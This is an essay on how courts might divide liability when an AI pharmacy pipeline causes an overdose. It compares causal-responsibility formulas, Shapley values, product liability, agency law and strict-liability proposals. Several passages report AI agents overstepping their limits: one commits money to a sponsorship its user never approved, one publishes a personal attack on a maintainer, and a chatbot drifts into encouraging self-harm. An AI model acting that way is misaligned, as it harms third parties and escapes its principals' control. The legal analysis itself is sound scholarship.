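Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure how close a cause came to being decisive by counting the changes in the contingency it needs. In their example of an election with eleven voters, if the winner gets six votes and the loser five, each of the six was decisive. If the winner gets all eleven, five other people would have to switch before any one vote mattered. The basic definition only sorts votes into causes and non-causes, but it seems natural to call each voter in the unanimous election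 less responsible than each of the six.

They define the degree of responsibility as 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the factor decisive. A factor that is not a cause gets 0. Each winning voter therefore has degree 1 in the 6–5 election and 1/6 in the 11–0 election.

In variant 4, the model's error was decisive without any changes, so k is 0 and the developer's degree is 1. The missing warning would have become decisive after one change, unmuting the warnings, so the tool provider's degree is 1/2. The clinician's degree is also 1/2, because her muting would have become decisive if the database had sent its warning.

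These degrees cannot serve directly as shares because they add up to 2 here and to 6 in the close election. Halpern warns that they do not behave like probabilities. Dividing each degree by the total would convert them into payments, though he and Chockler do not propose this step. The developer would then pay $500,000, and the tool provider and the clinician would pay $250,000 each.

Rescaling loses some of the information the measure was designed to capture. Each company has degree 1 in variant 1, where each fault was necessary, and degree 1/2 in variant 2, where neither was. After rescaling, each company pays $500,000 in both variants.

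### The Shapley value

The American mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a different calculation in 1953, for dividing the gains of cooperation among the players in a game. To apply it to an accident, start with a pipeline in which everyone was careful and add the faults one at a time. Whichever fault turns a safe outcome into an overdose gets the whole harm for that order of joining. A party's Shapley value is its average over all possible orders. With three parties there are six:

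| Order in which the faults join | Fault that completes the overdose |
|---|---|
| Model error, missing warning, muting | Missing warning |
| Model error, muting, missing warning | Muting |
| Missing warning, model error, muting | Model error |
| Missing warning, muting, model error | Model error |
| Muting, model error, missing warning | Model error |
| Muting, missing warning, model error | Model error |

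The model's error completes the overdose in four orders out of six, and each of the other faults does so in one. The values are therefore 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, or about $667,000 for the developer and $167,000 each for the tool provider and the clinician. (These orders are a device for averaging, and have nothing to do with which fault came first in time.)

Shapley values need no rescaling, because exactly one fault completes the harm in each order. They also have mathematical support that the rescaled degrees lack. Shapley proved that his rule is the only one with four properties: the shares add up to the whole, parties in interchangeable positions get equal shares, a party that never makes a difference gets nothing, and each party's shares in two separate games add up to its share in the two combined.

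The developer owes $167,000 more under this method than under the other, on the same facts and the same equation. The results differ because the degree of responsibility depends only on the smallest change that would make a fault decisive, while the Shapley value depends on how often the fault is decisive. The missing warning is one change away from being decisive, but it completes the overdose in only one of the six possible orders, where the model has already erred and the clinician has not yet muted anything.

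The gap widens as more safeguards fail. Suppose ten parties each neglected a safeguard, and all ten safeguards had to work to stop the overdose. Each party has a degree of responsibility of 1/10, so after rescaling the ten pay half between them, and the developer still pays $500,000. Under the Shapley calculation, a failed safeguard completes the overdose only when the model's error joins first, which happens in one in eleven of the possible orders. The ten careless parties then pay about $91,000 between them. That seems a poor result for a court that wants people to look after safeguards, since each additional careless party reduces their combined bill.

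Some evidence suggests that people reason in roughly these ways. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that the degree of responsibility qualitatively matches how people allocate responsibility. Halpern mentions later experimental work suggesting that people also consider how many routes lead to a situation in which the factor is decisive. That number affects the Shapley value but not the degree of responsibility. A rough match with intuition is not enough for a court to choose between formulas whose results differ by $167,000.

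### Two proposals for AI agents

Two papers from 2026 apply related ideas to AI agents. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, propose a "responsibility tensor", which is a three-dimensional table. It has an entry for each combination of party, harmful event and dimension of responsibility, with dimensions such as law, professional standards and ethics. Filling it in requires four inputs:

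- a map showing which party built, deployed or maintained each component
- each party's causal contribution, defined as the probability of the harm given what happened, minus the probability if we neutralise that party's decisions and hold the rest fixed
- a judgement about whether a reasonably informed party in that role should have foreseen the harm
- a weight for each dimension, which people have to choose, preferably before anything goes wrong

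A party's responsibility is proportional to its causal contribution if the harm was foreseeable, and zero if it was not. Any remaining responsibility goes to institutions that could have closed the gap, for example through standards or certification.

This scheme measures causal contribution with a probabilistic but-for test, so it has the same problems as that test. On a plain reading, the tool provider and the clinician both score zero in variant 4, and the developer is assigned all the responsibility. In variant 2 the developer and the database company both score zero, and institutions are assigned all the responsibility for the overdose. Hu and colleagues include a rule that no foreseeable contributor may escape responsibility because the system is complex, but the rule applies only to parties whose causal contribution is above zero. Replacing the subtraction with a Shapley calculation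 would fix this, but their paper doesn't do so.

They also did not test the tensor on a real accident. Their experiments trained monitors to predict, from the early steps of a task, whether an AI agent was about to fail. The monitors did much better than chance on four benchmarks of web, customer service and computing tasks. However, a prediction of failure supplies at most one of the two terms in the subtraction. The experiments did not measure the other term, which is what would have happened without a given party.

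Their worked example is a simulated web-navigation task. One warning sign was a badly aimed search query, with an estimated failure risk of 0.51. They attribute it to the developer of the agent's search skill for not setting limits on retrieval. They hold the platform operator responsible for a detour to an outside search engine. Both attributions may be sensible, but people made them by interpreting the warning signs, and the example doesn't include a numerical causal share for any party.

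*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes a graph for courts to use. Its nodes are people, companies and AI agents, and its arrows represent commands, design choices and other influences between them. The fact-finder labels each arrow Heavy, Moderate or Light after considering evidence of the goal the system was designed for, the risks it could predict, and the quality of its safeguards. This evidence comes from material a claimant's lawyer would demand in litigation, such as internal emails, test reports and system logs. One internal email about a risk might justify a Moderate label, while repeated warnings that managers overrode for commercial reasons might justify a Heavy one.

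Unlike Hu and colleagues, Mukherjee and Chang work with real disputes, applying the graph to five that involve a robotaxi, tenant screening, hiring software, gunshot detection and rent-setting software. These cases illustrate the method more than they test it, because Mukherjee and Chang choose the labels themselves from court filings and public reports, they calculate no percentages, and nobody else repeats the labelling to check that the results match. They say a court could use a scale of 1 to 5 instead, but they give no rule for turning several weighted arrows into shares of a loss.

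A more fundamental limitation, acknowledged in a footnote, is that the framework does not address causation in fact. The labels measure something closer to culpability. A court would have to decide that the tool provider in variant 4 was a cause before it could use the graph to help decide how much that mattered.

### Who draws the model

All of these methods start from someone's description of the system, and the parties in a lawsuit will want different descriptions. In the robotaxi dispute, for example, a human driver hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw the pedestrian into the path of a car operated by Cruise. The car's software misclassified the crash as a side collision and pulled the car over, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet. The key nodes in Mukherjee and Chang's graph are Cruise and its software. That is reasonable if the question is whether Cruise was at fault, but a graph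 for dividing the damages would also need a node for the driver who hit the pedestrian first.

In Variant 3, the choice of model changes how much each company pays. If the model includes only the two orders and the overdose, and either order is enough to cause the overdose, each company has degree 1/2 and pays $500,000. If the model also includes which order the pharmacy filled, the company behind the rejected order has degree 0 and the other company pays the full amount. Chockler and Halpern report the same shift in a standard philosophical example, in which two children throw rocks at a bottle and one rock arrives first.

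Halpern views this as "a feature of the definition" because it moves the dispute to which model better represents the facts, which lawyers argue about anyway. He compares the missing variable to a piece of evidence. If two people fired at a victim, the prosecutor shows which side the bullet entered from, and a model of the shooting needs a variable for that too. This is a good answer for variant 3, where only one of the two models includes a fact that everybody agrees on.

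It works less well when both models are accurate and one is merely more detailed. Suppose the developer's model normally checks its own doses, so that "the model erred" really covers two failures, a misreading and a failed self-check, both necessary for the overdose. Or suppose the database sent no warning because its alert rule was off *and* its message service was down, either of which would have been enough. Nothing about variant 4 has changed except the level of detail, but the shares move:

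| Description of the pipeline | Method | Developer | Tool provider | Clinician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fault per party | Degree of responsibility, rescaled | $500,000 | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| One fault per party | Shapley value | $667,000 | $167,000 | $167,000 |
| Model error split in two | Degree of responsibility, rescaled | $667,000 | $167,000 | $167,000 |
| Model error split in two | Shapley value | $833,000 | $83,000 | $83,000 |
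| Missing warning split in two | Degree of responsibility, rescaled | $500,000 | $333,000 | $167,000 |
| Missing warning split in two | Shapley value | $750,000 | $167,000 | $83,000 |

The clinician's bill ranges from $83,000 to $250,000, although she did the same thing in every row.

The natural reply is to treat each party as a single unit however many of its components failed, as Hu and colleagues' map from parties to components suggests. Only the first two rows of the table would then be legitimate, but the shares would depend on who owns what. If the developer had bought the database company before the accident, the merged company's faults would have been enough to cause the overdose by themselves. Muting would then add nothing, and the clinician's share would be zero under either method. It's hard to see why a corporate takeover should relieve her of responsibility.

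A similar problem arises with quantities, because the degree of responsibility depends on which values a variable can take. The structural model reproduces Wright and Puppe's disagreement about the two factories, which discharged fifteen and eleven units of waste when fifteen were enough to do the damage. If the larger factory's variable can only be "all" or "nothing", the smaller factory has degree 0. If values in between are allowed, we can imagine the larger factory discharging, say, ten units, which makes the smaller factory decisive and gives it degree 1/2.

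Halpern works through a voting version of this and notes that, awkwardly, the smaller party's degree stays at 1/2 even if it controls one vote and the larger party controls a thousand. One repair he suggests is to give bigger contributors more weight, although someone then has to choose the weights. Another is to use the proportion of possible changes that would make the smaller party decisive, which gives 3/8 instead of 1/2 when the larger bloc has eight votes and the smaller has three. He says that he had not explored the consequences of the second repair, and that legal uses may need yet another definition.

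### What counts as normal

Equations alone cannot always identify the causes that people would accept. In one of Halpern's examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, but the assassin has already decided not to use poison, and the person survives. The equation for survival has the same form as the one for two fires that could each burn down a forest, so the basic definition makes the antidote a cause of the survival, which most people would deny.

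Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock solve this problem by ranking situations according to how normal they are. A contingency counts only if the imagined situation is at least as normal as the real one. Poisoning is abnormal, so the antidote no longer qualifies as a cause.

The ranking can decide who pays in variant 4. The missing warning counts as a cause only because we can imagine a situation in which the warning went out and the clinician had warnings on. Suppose that nearly all clinicians mute these warnings. The imagined situation is then more normal than the real one in one respect, since databases usually send their warnings, and less normal in another, since clinicians usually don't see them. In the bodyguard case, Halpern treats two situations that compare in this mixed way as unranked, and excludes the imagined one. If we do the same here, the tool provider is no longer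 a cause. Neither is the clinician, because her muting counted as a cause only through the same imagined situation. The developer therefore owes the full $1,000,000.

Halpern acknowledges that a modeller could get rid of almost any cause by choosing a suitable ranking, but he replies that normality is not a free choice. Psychologists have studied what people treat as normal, including what is frequent, morally required or conventional, and the law has its own standards. If a seat belt breaks in a crash, for example, we can ask whether it met the legal standard for strength.

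The reply helps in the dosing case because that case assumes that muting the warnings was a breach of duty. A court that ranks situations by legal duty instead of by frequency would treat leaving warnings on as normal, and the formula would again give the original shares. But the court must then decide who breached a duty before it can calculate causal shares. If muting is both very common and arguably careless, half of the damages may depend on that decision, which the formula takes as an input.

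### Causal weight and fault

Both methods give the tool provider and the clinician equal shares in variant 4, because the two faults have the same position in the equation. The shares would be equal even if the tool provider had ignored an outage for six months and the clinician had muted warnings for one afternoon after a run of false alarms. American juries would treat the two parties very differently, because they weigh conduct as well as causal connection when they assign percentages.

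Chockler and Halpern give a partial answer by distinguishing responsibility from "blame", which is the degree of responsibility a party should have expected its action to have, given what it knew or ought to have known. In their example, one rifle in a firing squad of ten has live bullets, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 and the others 0, but each has degree of blame 1/10.

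Blame can differ between the database company and the clinician. In an invented example, both should have known that half of clinicians mute warnings and that the database fails to send one warning in a hundred. Among orders in which the model errs, a company that sends no warning has a degree of responsibility of 1 if the clinician is listening and 1/2 if she has muted warnings, for an average of 0.75. A clinician who mutes warnings averages 0.995, because the warning would almost always have arrived. (Averaging over all orders, as the definition requires, would reduce both numbers by the same proportion.) The clinician is more to blame than the company because she disabled a safeguard that she could expect to work.

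That is an improvement, and it fits negligence law's test of what a reasonable person would have foreseen. But it still leaves out how easily each party could have acted differently. Chockler and Halpern say that their definitions deliberately ignore intentions and possible alternative actions. Alternatives are central in negligence, where a court asks what precaution was available and how burdensome it would have been. The company's blame is 0.75 whether restoring the database's warnings would have taken one engineer ten minutes or a year.

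## The view that responsibility follows control over the task

Some legal scholars focus on what each party could have done differently, which the formulas for causal shares leave out. They doubt that causation can distinguish between the parties to an AI pipeline, because almost every party is a cause, as the 300 users were under the NESS test. In a report that the Berkman Klein Center (2025) quotes, Beatriz Botero Arcila, a law professor at Sciences Po in Paris, makes the related point that when many companies contribute to an opaque system, it is hard to identify the mistakes that led to an accident. These scholars would assign liability to whoever controlled the choice that went wrong.

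Control is often easier to prove than causation. Contracts, settings and permissions show who could pick the database or require a pharmacist's approval, even if nobody learns why the model misread a unit. And the threat of liability can make a party more careful only if that party can change something.

The United Kingdom already treats self-driving cars this way. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief, explains that once a car is driving itself, UK law stops treating the person inside as the driver. Insurers compensate victims and can then recover the money from the manufacturer or software developer. Interface proposes five levels of autonomy for AI agents. Liability stays largely with the user at levels 1 and 2, starts moving to developers and integrators at levels 3 and 4, and falls more heavily on developers and providers at level 5, where the agent decides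 and acts with little human involvement. But the scheme sorts everyone into two groups, developers and users, so a court couldn't use it to decide whether the model developer, the pharmacy or the database company should pay for an overdose.

### Suppliers of sound components

American product liability law distinguishes between suppliers through the component parts doctrine. The Tennessee Supreme Court's *McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation, et al* (2001) illustrates it. Davis, a worker at a microwave-oven factory, reached into a metal press to remove scrap. A colleague restarted the line from the master control panel, and the press crushed Davis's hand. Komatsu's press had a light curtain, an infrared beam that stops the line when anything interrupts it. But the line's layout put a robot in the path of the beam, so the line could run only with the light curtain off.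 Another company, Orii, had drawn the layout to the factory owner's specifications.

Davis's own expert criticised the line, not the press. A federal judge ruled for Komatsu, and the appeals court then asked the Tennessee Supreme Court whether state law included the component parts doctrine. The court said that it did, and adopted section 5 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability. Under section 5, the seller of a component is liable for harm caused by the finished product in two situations:

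- The component is defective in itself, and that defect causes the harm.
- The seller takes a substantial part in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

A seller takes a substantial part if, for example, it designs a component specially for the product or plays a large role in choosing which component to use. Building to the buyer's specifications or giving technical advice is not enough. The official comments explain that without this limit, every supplier would need the expertise to review its customers' designs. According to The Florida Bar, the seller of a sound component generally has no duty to warn about the dangers of the finished product either.

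Botero Arcila's *AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Tort Law*, uses this body of law to divide responsibility for AI. It distinguishes three stages: programming, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model for a particular job) and implementation. It argues that courts should consider the parties' relative expertise, the stage where safety measures would be most efficient, the context of deployment, whether a supplier should have foreseen the particular use, and how far each party participated in the harmful outcome.

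A base model looks like Komatsu's press if it works acceptably in general use and the pharmacy connects it to an ordering system without a check that the system needs. But it is hard to decide what "defective in itself" means for a component with so many uses. Misreading three units in 10,000 may be tolerable in a homework helper but not in a pharmacy. Developers will usually escape liability if courts judge the model by its general use, but judging it by each customer's use would require developers to study each customer's business, which the doctrine is meant to avoid. Botero Arcila's foreseeability factor suggests a compromise in which a developer that markets its model to pharmacies has to meet a pharmacy's standard.

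One American court has already applied section 5 to a language model, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about the death of a 14-year-old who had used a Character.AI chatbot. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the judge allowed several claims to proceed without deciding whether they were true, including one against Google as a component supplier. The judge indicated that Google would not count as a supplier merely because the chatbot company had used similar technology that Google had made public. But the complaint also alleged that Google had contributed technology to the chatbot's development and provided computing power without which there would have been no product, which, if true, was enough to make Google a substantial participant. A developer that sells standard access to a model and has no part in the customer's design seems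 much less likely to be liable.

With a fine-tuned model, it matters who did the tuning. If the pharmacy trained the model on its own order records and this introduced the misreading, the pharmacy created the defect. If the developer's engineers tuned the model for the pharmacy, they designed a component specially for that product, and the developer can't easily claim to be a bystander. An article abstract on Private Law Theory likewise bases liability for fine-tuning on the capacity to control. To test whether the tuning introduced the misreading, an expert can run the same order through the original model many times. If the original misreads the unit as often as the tuned model does, the fault probably came from the developer.

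A called tool can similarly be sound or defective. If the database sends a correct warning and the pharmacy's software discards it, the database is sound, like the light curtain that the factory switched off. If it fails to send a warning it should have sent, it is defective. Corrupted entries are harder to classify because American courts have traditionally treated the contents of books as information rather than a product. One federal appeals court refused to hold a publisher liable for dangerous errors in a mushroom encyclopedia. The patient's claim over a corrupted entry might therefore depend on whether the court sees the database as a safety device or a reference book.

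Both parts of section 5 still require that a defect *cause* the harm, so in an overdetermined case like variant 2 the court needs something like the NESS test.

### Three kinds of interaction

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) examines the relationship between the user and the agent instead of the one between suppliers. Its framework borrows from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued that people act together only if they intend the joint activity, have plans that fit together, respond to each other, stay committed, and all know that these conditions hold. Yao does not think AI agents meet these conditions, but uses them to find where apparent cooperation broke down, and then applies the rule that courts use when cooperation between people breaks down in the same way.

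The court takes the record of the interaction and asks four questions about the harmful step:

1. Had a human set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of recorded subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step?
3. Was the step within the agent's stated capabilities and permissions?
4. Did the agent take a high-risk step, such as one that was irreversible or affected a third party, without asking for confirmation?

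The answers place the step in one of three categories, one of which has two forms.

| Interaction | Legal rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pure tool use: the human controls each step | Ordinary rules on defective products and failure to warn | A calculator or a search query |
| Collaborative planning, where the AI pursues a human's goal | Independent-contractor rule: someone who sets only the goal is generally not liable for the methods | An agent that bought a sponsorship nobody had asked for |
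| Collaborative planning, where a human follows the AI's advice | Professional negligence if the human fails to check; negligent misrepresentation if the developer hid the uncertainty | Lawyers who filed invented cases from ChatGPT in *Mata v. Avianca* |
| Autonomous drift: the agent substitutes a goal of its own | The user is not liable; the developer is strictly liable for a defective design | A companion chatbot that drifts into encouraging self-harm |

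In the sponsorship case, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao classes the sponsorship as collaborative planning because it was a way of getting the man to Davos, even though the man never approved it. Liability may then fall on the developer, tool provider or deployer that let the agent make the commitment without a spending cap or confirmation. The man would share the blame if he had knowingly given the agent general authority to spend.

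An incident can also change category partway through. In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. The agent's operator had asked it to find bugs, submit fixes and blog about the work, an arrangement that counts as collaborative planning. Yao thinks the interaction shifted towards drift when the agent wrote the attack.

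The rule for drift comes from employment law. Employers are generally liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, but not for those committed on a "frolic", meaning a substantial departure for the employee's own purposes. The victim of a frolic can still sue the employee, but nobody can sue a chatbot, so Yao needs a separate rule, strict product liability, to make the developer pay. The frolic analogy may explain why the user isn't liable, but it doesn't explain why the developer should pay instead of the company that deployed the chatbot.

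The independent-contractor analogy has a similar gap, because excusing a customer is easier to accept when the contractor is a business the victim can sue. Yao does propose a standard of care for whoever supplies the agent: the agent should get confirmation before high-risk actions, show its sources and uncertainty, check during long tasks that it is still pursuing the user's goal, and keep reliable records. But the framework has no rule for dividing liability among suppliers. Yao also acknowledges that nobody has tested the framework against court decisions, and that users may get into the habit of clicking through confirmations.

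### Treating the agent's acts as its principal's

Agency law offers a simpler answer. A principal is a person or company on whose behalf an agent acts. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026), a paper published by Stanford, argues that courts can attribute an AI agent's conduct to a human or corporate principal without treating the AI as a legal person. American statutes on electronic contracts already let software bind a company to a deal that no human reviewed. In tort, an employer is liable for wrongs an employee commits within the scope of employment, even if the employer was careful. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal similarly rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own statements.

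Gervais and Nay separate three questions: whether an AI has legal status, whose conduct its behaviour counts as, and how to regulate and insure it. They also list five factors that should help a court decide whether to treat an AI's conduct as intentional:

- how much initiative it takes
- whether it persists in a goal when it meets obstacles
- whether its design encourages people to rely on it
- whether anyone can explain its behaviour
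- how risky the setting is, or how vulnerable the users are

In the paper's experiment, agents kept to their objective in all fifty trials in which one approach after another failed. This is some evidence that the agents acted purposefully, but it has little bearing on the dosing case, because a model that misreads a unit is not trying to cause an overdose. The patient's claim therefore has to rest on the part of agency law that covers careless employees.

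Gervais and Nay disagree with Yao about whether vague instructions reduce a user's liability. Yao compares a user who specifies only the goal to someone hiring an independent contractor, and so considers the user less likely to be liable. Gervais and Nay argue that someone who delegates discretion bears the risk of how the agent uses it, so a broader mandate means more liability. An agent told to "negotiate the best available terms" exposes its principal to more claims than one given a fixed price list.

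Gervais and Nay seem to be right about companies that deploy agents for profit. A pharmacy should not be able to reduce its liability by giving its agent vaguer instructions. Yao's rule is more attractive for a consumer who buys a finished agent and can do little to inspect or limit it. But if the same agent acts for both the company that runs it and the consumer who gave it a task, a court must still decide which of them is the principal. Gervais and Nay describe what developers, deployers, integrators and users each control and say that responsibility should be distributed "accordingly", which does not settle that question.

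Attribution, which treats the AI agent's order as the pharmacy's own act, could help the patient a great deal because it might spare her from sorting out the causes inside the pipeline. Similarly, if a human pharmacist had ordered ten times the right dose, the patient would sue the pharmacy over the order without having to work out which of the pharmacist's thoughts went wrong.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, doubts that the rules on employers' liability can be applied so easily to AI. An employer is liable for an employee only if the employee committed a tort, so a court would have to decide whether the AI itself was negligent. Ramakrishnan imagines a user who falls ill after a model wrongly tells them that a mushroom is edible. If the model invented the answer, a court might call the model negligent. If the answer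 came from a database that the developer had connected to the model, the court would have to ask whether the model should have distrusted the database. Ramakrishnan finds it absurd that the developer's liability could depend on this, when the obvious question is whether the developer was careless in supplying the information. A corrupted entry in the dose-limit database would raise the same problem.

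A court could instead compare the AI's error rate with that of competent professionals. Ramakrishnan objects that this becomes circular once most professionals use the same model, because the model's own performance then determines the standard it has to meet. The objection is serious in the long run. For now, it is weaker in a case against a pharmacy than in one against the developer of a general-purpose model, since pharmacists have an established standard of care and a tenfold overdose would normally fall below it.

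Scope of employment also limits a principal's liability. In Ramakrishnan's example, a user sends an agent to buy party supplies, and the agent defrauds a stranger in an unrelated conversation. Because the fraud has nothing to do with the agent's task, neither the user nor the developer would ordinarily be liable as the agent's principal. Under Yao's framework, the fraud would probably count as drift, and the developer would be strictly liable.

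### Agents that choose other agents

Most of these rules assume that a person chose the parts of the system, or at least authorised the agent that caused the harm. Anita Srinivasan, in a June 2026 post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, argues that this assumption fails for newer systems. A coordinating agent receives a request, divides it into subtasks and assigns them to specialist agents, often from other companies, that it selects while running. No human chooses the combination, and the deployer may not know which agents took part.

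Suppose the pharmacy's coordinating agent finds one company's agent to calculate the dose and another's to prepare the order. The calculating agent reports the total for ten days of treatment. The ordering agent treats that total as a daily dose, so the patient receives ten times the correct dose every day. Each agent worked as documented. Neither is defective in itself, and neither supplier helped integrate them, so section 5 protects both suppliers. If nobody counts as the assembler, the patient may have no product liability claim.

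Srinivasan sees the same gap in agency law, which looks for a principal who authorised the agent's actions. California's AB 316 stops defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from blaming its autonomy, but it does not settle who pays when three companies' agents interact. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, which argues more broadly that agentic AI sometimes has no identifiable human in the position of responsibility.

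The natural reply is to treat whoever runs the coordinating agent as the assembler. The pharmacy chose the system that selected the two specialist agents. It could have restricted that system to partners it had tested, or required every agent to state doses in the same form. Agency law supports this reply, since the test Gervais and Nay apply is whether the principal authorised the *type* of transaction, not whether it foresaw the particular one. If the pharmacy authorised its agent to hire specialists, it should not escape liability merely because it did not expect the agent's choice.

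One of Srinivasan's own proposals differs slightly in presuming that the *developer* of the coordinating agent bears primary responsibility unless the developer rebuts this with evidence. The difference matters if the pharmacy bought the coordinating agent ready-made. Under a control test, responsibility should depend on who could restrict the agent's choice of partners. The pharmacy is the better target if it left that setting open, but the developer is if the product had no such setting. The developer could also be liable under section 5 for taking a large part in choosing components, although the Restatement's drafters were thinking of human engineers, not a model that ranks other companies' agents.

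Both versions have problems when an agent delegates work that was delegated to it. The calculating agent might pass its work to a third company's agent, which would make the calculating agent a coordinator too. A court could hold each company responsible for any agent its own agent used, so the patient would sue the pharmacy and the pharmacy would seek compensation from the next company. But companies whose agents first interacted a second before the accident may have no contract covering losses, and without a log of each handoff the pharmacy may not know which company that is. The party running the coordinating agent may also be an individual who cannot pay.

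### Who answers in variant 1

In variant 1, the model's misreading and the database's failure to block the order were both necessary for the overdose. The table shows the result under each rule, leaving aside any ordinary negligence claim.

| Rule | Model developer | Tool provider | Pharmacy | Clinician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component parts doctrine | Liable if the misreading is a defect in the model itself | Liable if the failure to block is a defect in the database | Liable only if the agent is a product that it supplied | Not liable |
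| Yao's framework | Possibly liable, if it helped to build an agent that could order without confirmation | Liable under product rules if the database is a pure tool | Probably liable for letting the agent order without confirmation | Not liable, because she set only the goal |
| Agency law | Not liable as principal | Not liable as principal | Liable if the order fell below a pharmacist's standard | Not liable, because the agent acted for the pharmacy |
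| Coordinator as assembler | Same as under the component parts doctrine | Same as under the component parts doctrine | Liable as assembler if its agent chose the database while running and product rules apply | Not liable |

The pharmacy's position changes most. The dosing case assumes that the pharmacy took reasonable care, and agency law would make it pay anyway. Under Yao's standard, that assumption is doubtful, because an agent that places an irreversible drug order without confirmation would fail the standard.

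Agency law gives the patient the simplest claim, against a company that she knows and that chose to use the agent. But if the pharmacy pays her $1,000,000 and then tries to recover the money from the developer and the database company, it will still have to prove what each of them caused.

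## The view that developers should answer without proof of fault

Some scholars and campaigners would let victims claim compensation directly from the model developer, rather than starting with the pharmacy as agency law does. They would make the developer pay even if it had been careful.

The idea has gained attention in the United States because the Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House adviser David Sacks think existing liability laws would work better than new rules. But few precedents settle whether the developer or the business using the model has to pay.

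### Why start with the developer

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues for strict liability in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, forthcoming in the *Oregon Law Review*. Weil objects to negligence because nobody yet knows how to make an advanced model reliably safe, so a developer can take every reasonable precaution and still release a model that hurts people. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is adequate if careful use of AI agents still leaves third parties at risk.

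In the invented figures used earlier, even a carefully trained model misreads 2 orders in every 10,000. If each misreading causes a $1,000,000 injury and nothing downstream catches it, the losses average $200 per order. A careful developer pays none of that under negligence law but all of it under strict liability, so strict liability gives it a reason to look for better training methods, require pharmacies to check doses, or stay out of the pharmacy market.

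Weil also proposes punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's loss, for risks too large for any company to pay for afterwards. Suppose that out of every 1,000 failures of a certain kind, 999 cause $1 million of damage each and one causes a $100 billion catastrophe that bankrupts the developer. Ordinary damages would give the developer little incentive to consider the catastrophe. Adding about $100 million to the award for each smaller failure would make the developer account for that risk in advance. A misread unit of measurement probably doesn't indicate such a risk, so the proposal would add little to the patient's claim.

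The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has drafted a bill for legislators to adopt. The institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) gives three practical reasons for the bill, besides the danger of the technology itself.

The first argument for strict liability is that victims cannot see the design, training and safety decisions they would need to examine to prove carelessness. American courts can order a developer to hand over documents, but victims need money and experts to make sense of them. Strict liability makes much of that work unnecessary. Victims must still show that the model made an error, though, and companies also hold the records that would show this.

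The institute also argues that smaller firms have little ability to test or fix the underlying model. This is true of the misreading, which a pharmacy can detect but not fix, though not of many other failures in the same pipeline.

Its remaining argument is that strict liability alone would do little for small firms with weak bargaining power, because developers can use contracts to pass the loss on to them. A contract between the developer and the pharmacy can't take away the patient's claim, because she never signed it. But if the pharmacy has agreed to indemnify the developer (cover its losses), the patient can collect $1,000,000 from the developer, which can then recover the same amount from the pharmacy. The institute's bill makes such clauses void.

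### The comparison with explosives

American courts already impose strict liability for "abnormally dangerous activities", such as blasting. Under section 20 of the Restatement (Third), an activity qualifies if it is not in common use and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care.

Weil and the institute compare the development of advanced AI to these activities. The comparison is plausible for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Only a few companies train such models, so a court could find that training them is uncommon even if using them is not. The comparison is much weaker for a model that occasionally misreads a prescription, because pharmacists make dosing errors too and no court treats pharmacy as an abnormally dangerous activity.

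English law offers even less support for this view. Its nearest rule comes from *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which water from a reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. In *Transco v Stockport* (2003), the House of Lords treated the rule as protecting interests in land, and its judges said the rule does not cover personal injury.

The institute's bill limits the comparison to its strongest cases. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and powerful enough to cause catastrophic harm, defined as any of the following:

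- at least 100 deaths
- serious injury to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- at least $1 billion in property damage

One overdose falls far short of the bill's threshold, but the bill measures harm "per event or over any 12-month period", which appears to allow a court to add up many small accidents with a common cause. At 2 misreadings per 10,000 orders, a model would need to handle 2.5 million orders in a year to injure 500 people, if every misreading injured someone. A patient's right to sue under the bill could then depend on how many other people the same model had injured that year. This is an odd way to decide which patients get compensation, though it may be a sensible way to identify dangerous models.

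A product liability bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) treats the frontier developer as the model's manufacturer unless someone else alters the model substantially and unforeseeably. Deployers and distributors can also be jointly and severally liable, with shares based on their actual contribution to the harm.

### What the patient still has to prove

"Strict liability" covers two rules. Under product liability, an injured person has to identify a defect, but she doesn't have to if the law treats the developer's activity as abnormally dangerous.

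| What the patient must show | Negligence | Strict liability for a defect | Strict liability for a dangerous activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness by the developer | Yes | No | No |
| A defect in the model | No | Yes | No |
| Factual cause | The carelessness caused the overdose | The defect caused the overdose | The activity caused the overdose |
| Legal cause | The overdose is the kind of harm that made the conduct careless | The overdose is the kind of harm that made the model defective | The overdose is the kind of harm that made the activity abnormally dangerous |

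In variant 1, the model misreads a unit and the database fails to block the order. If the developer trained the model with all reasonable care, the patient loses a negligence claim against the developer. She can still win under strict liability if the court accepts the misreading as a defect, because a correct reading would have prevented the overdose.

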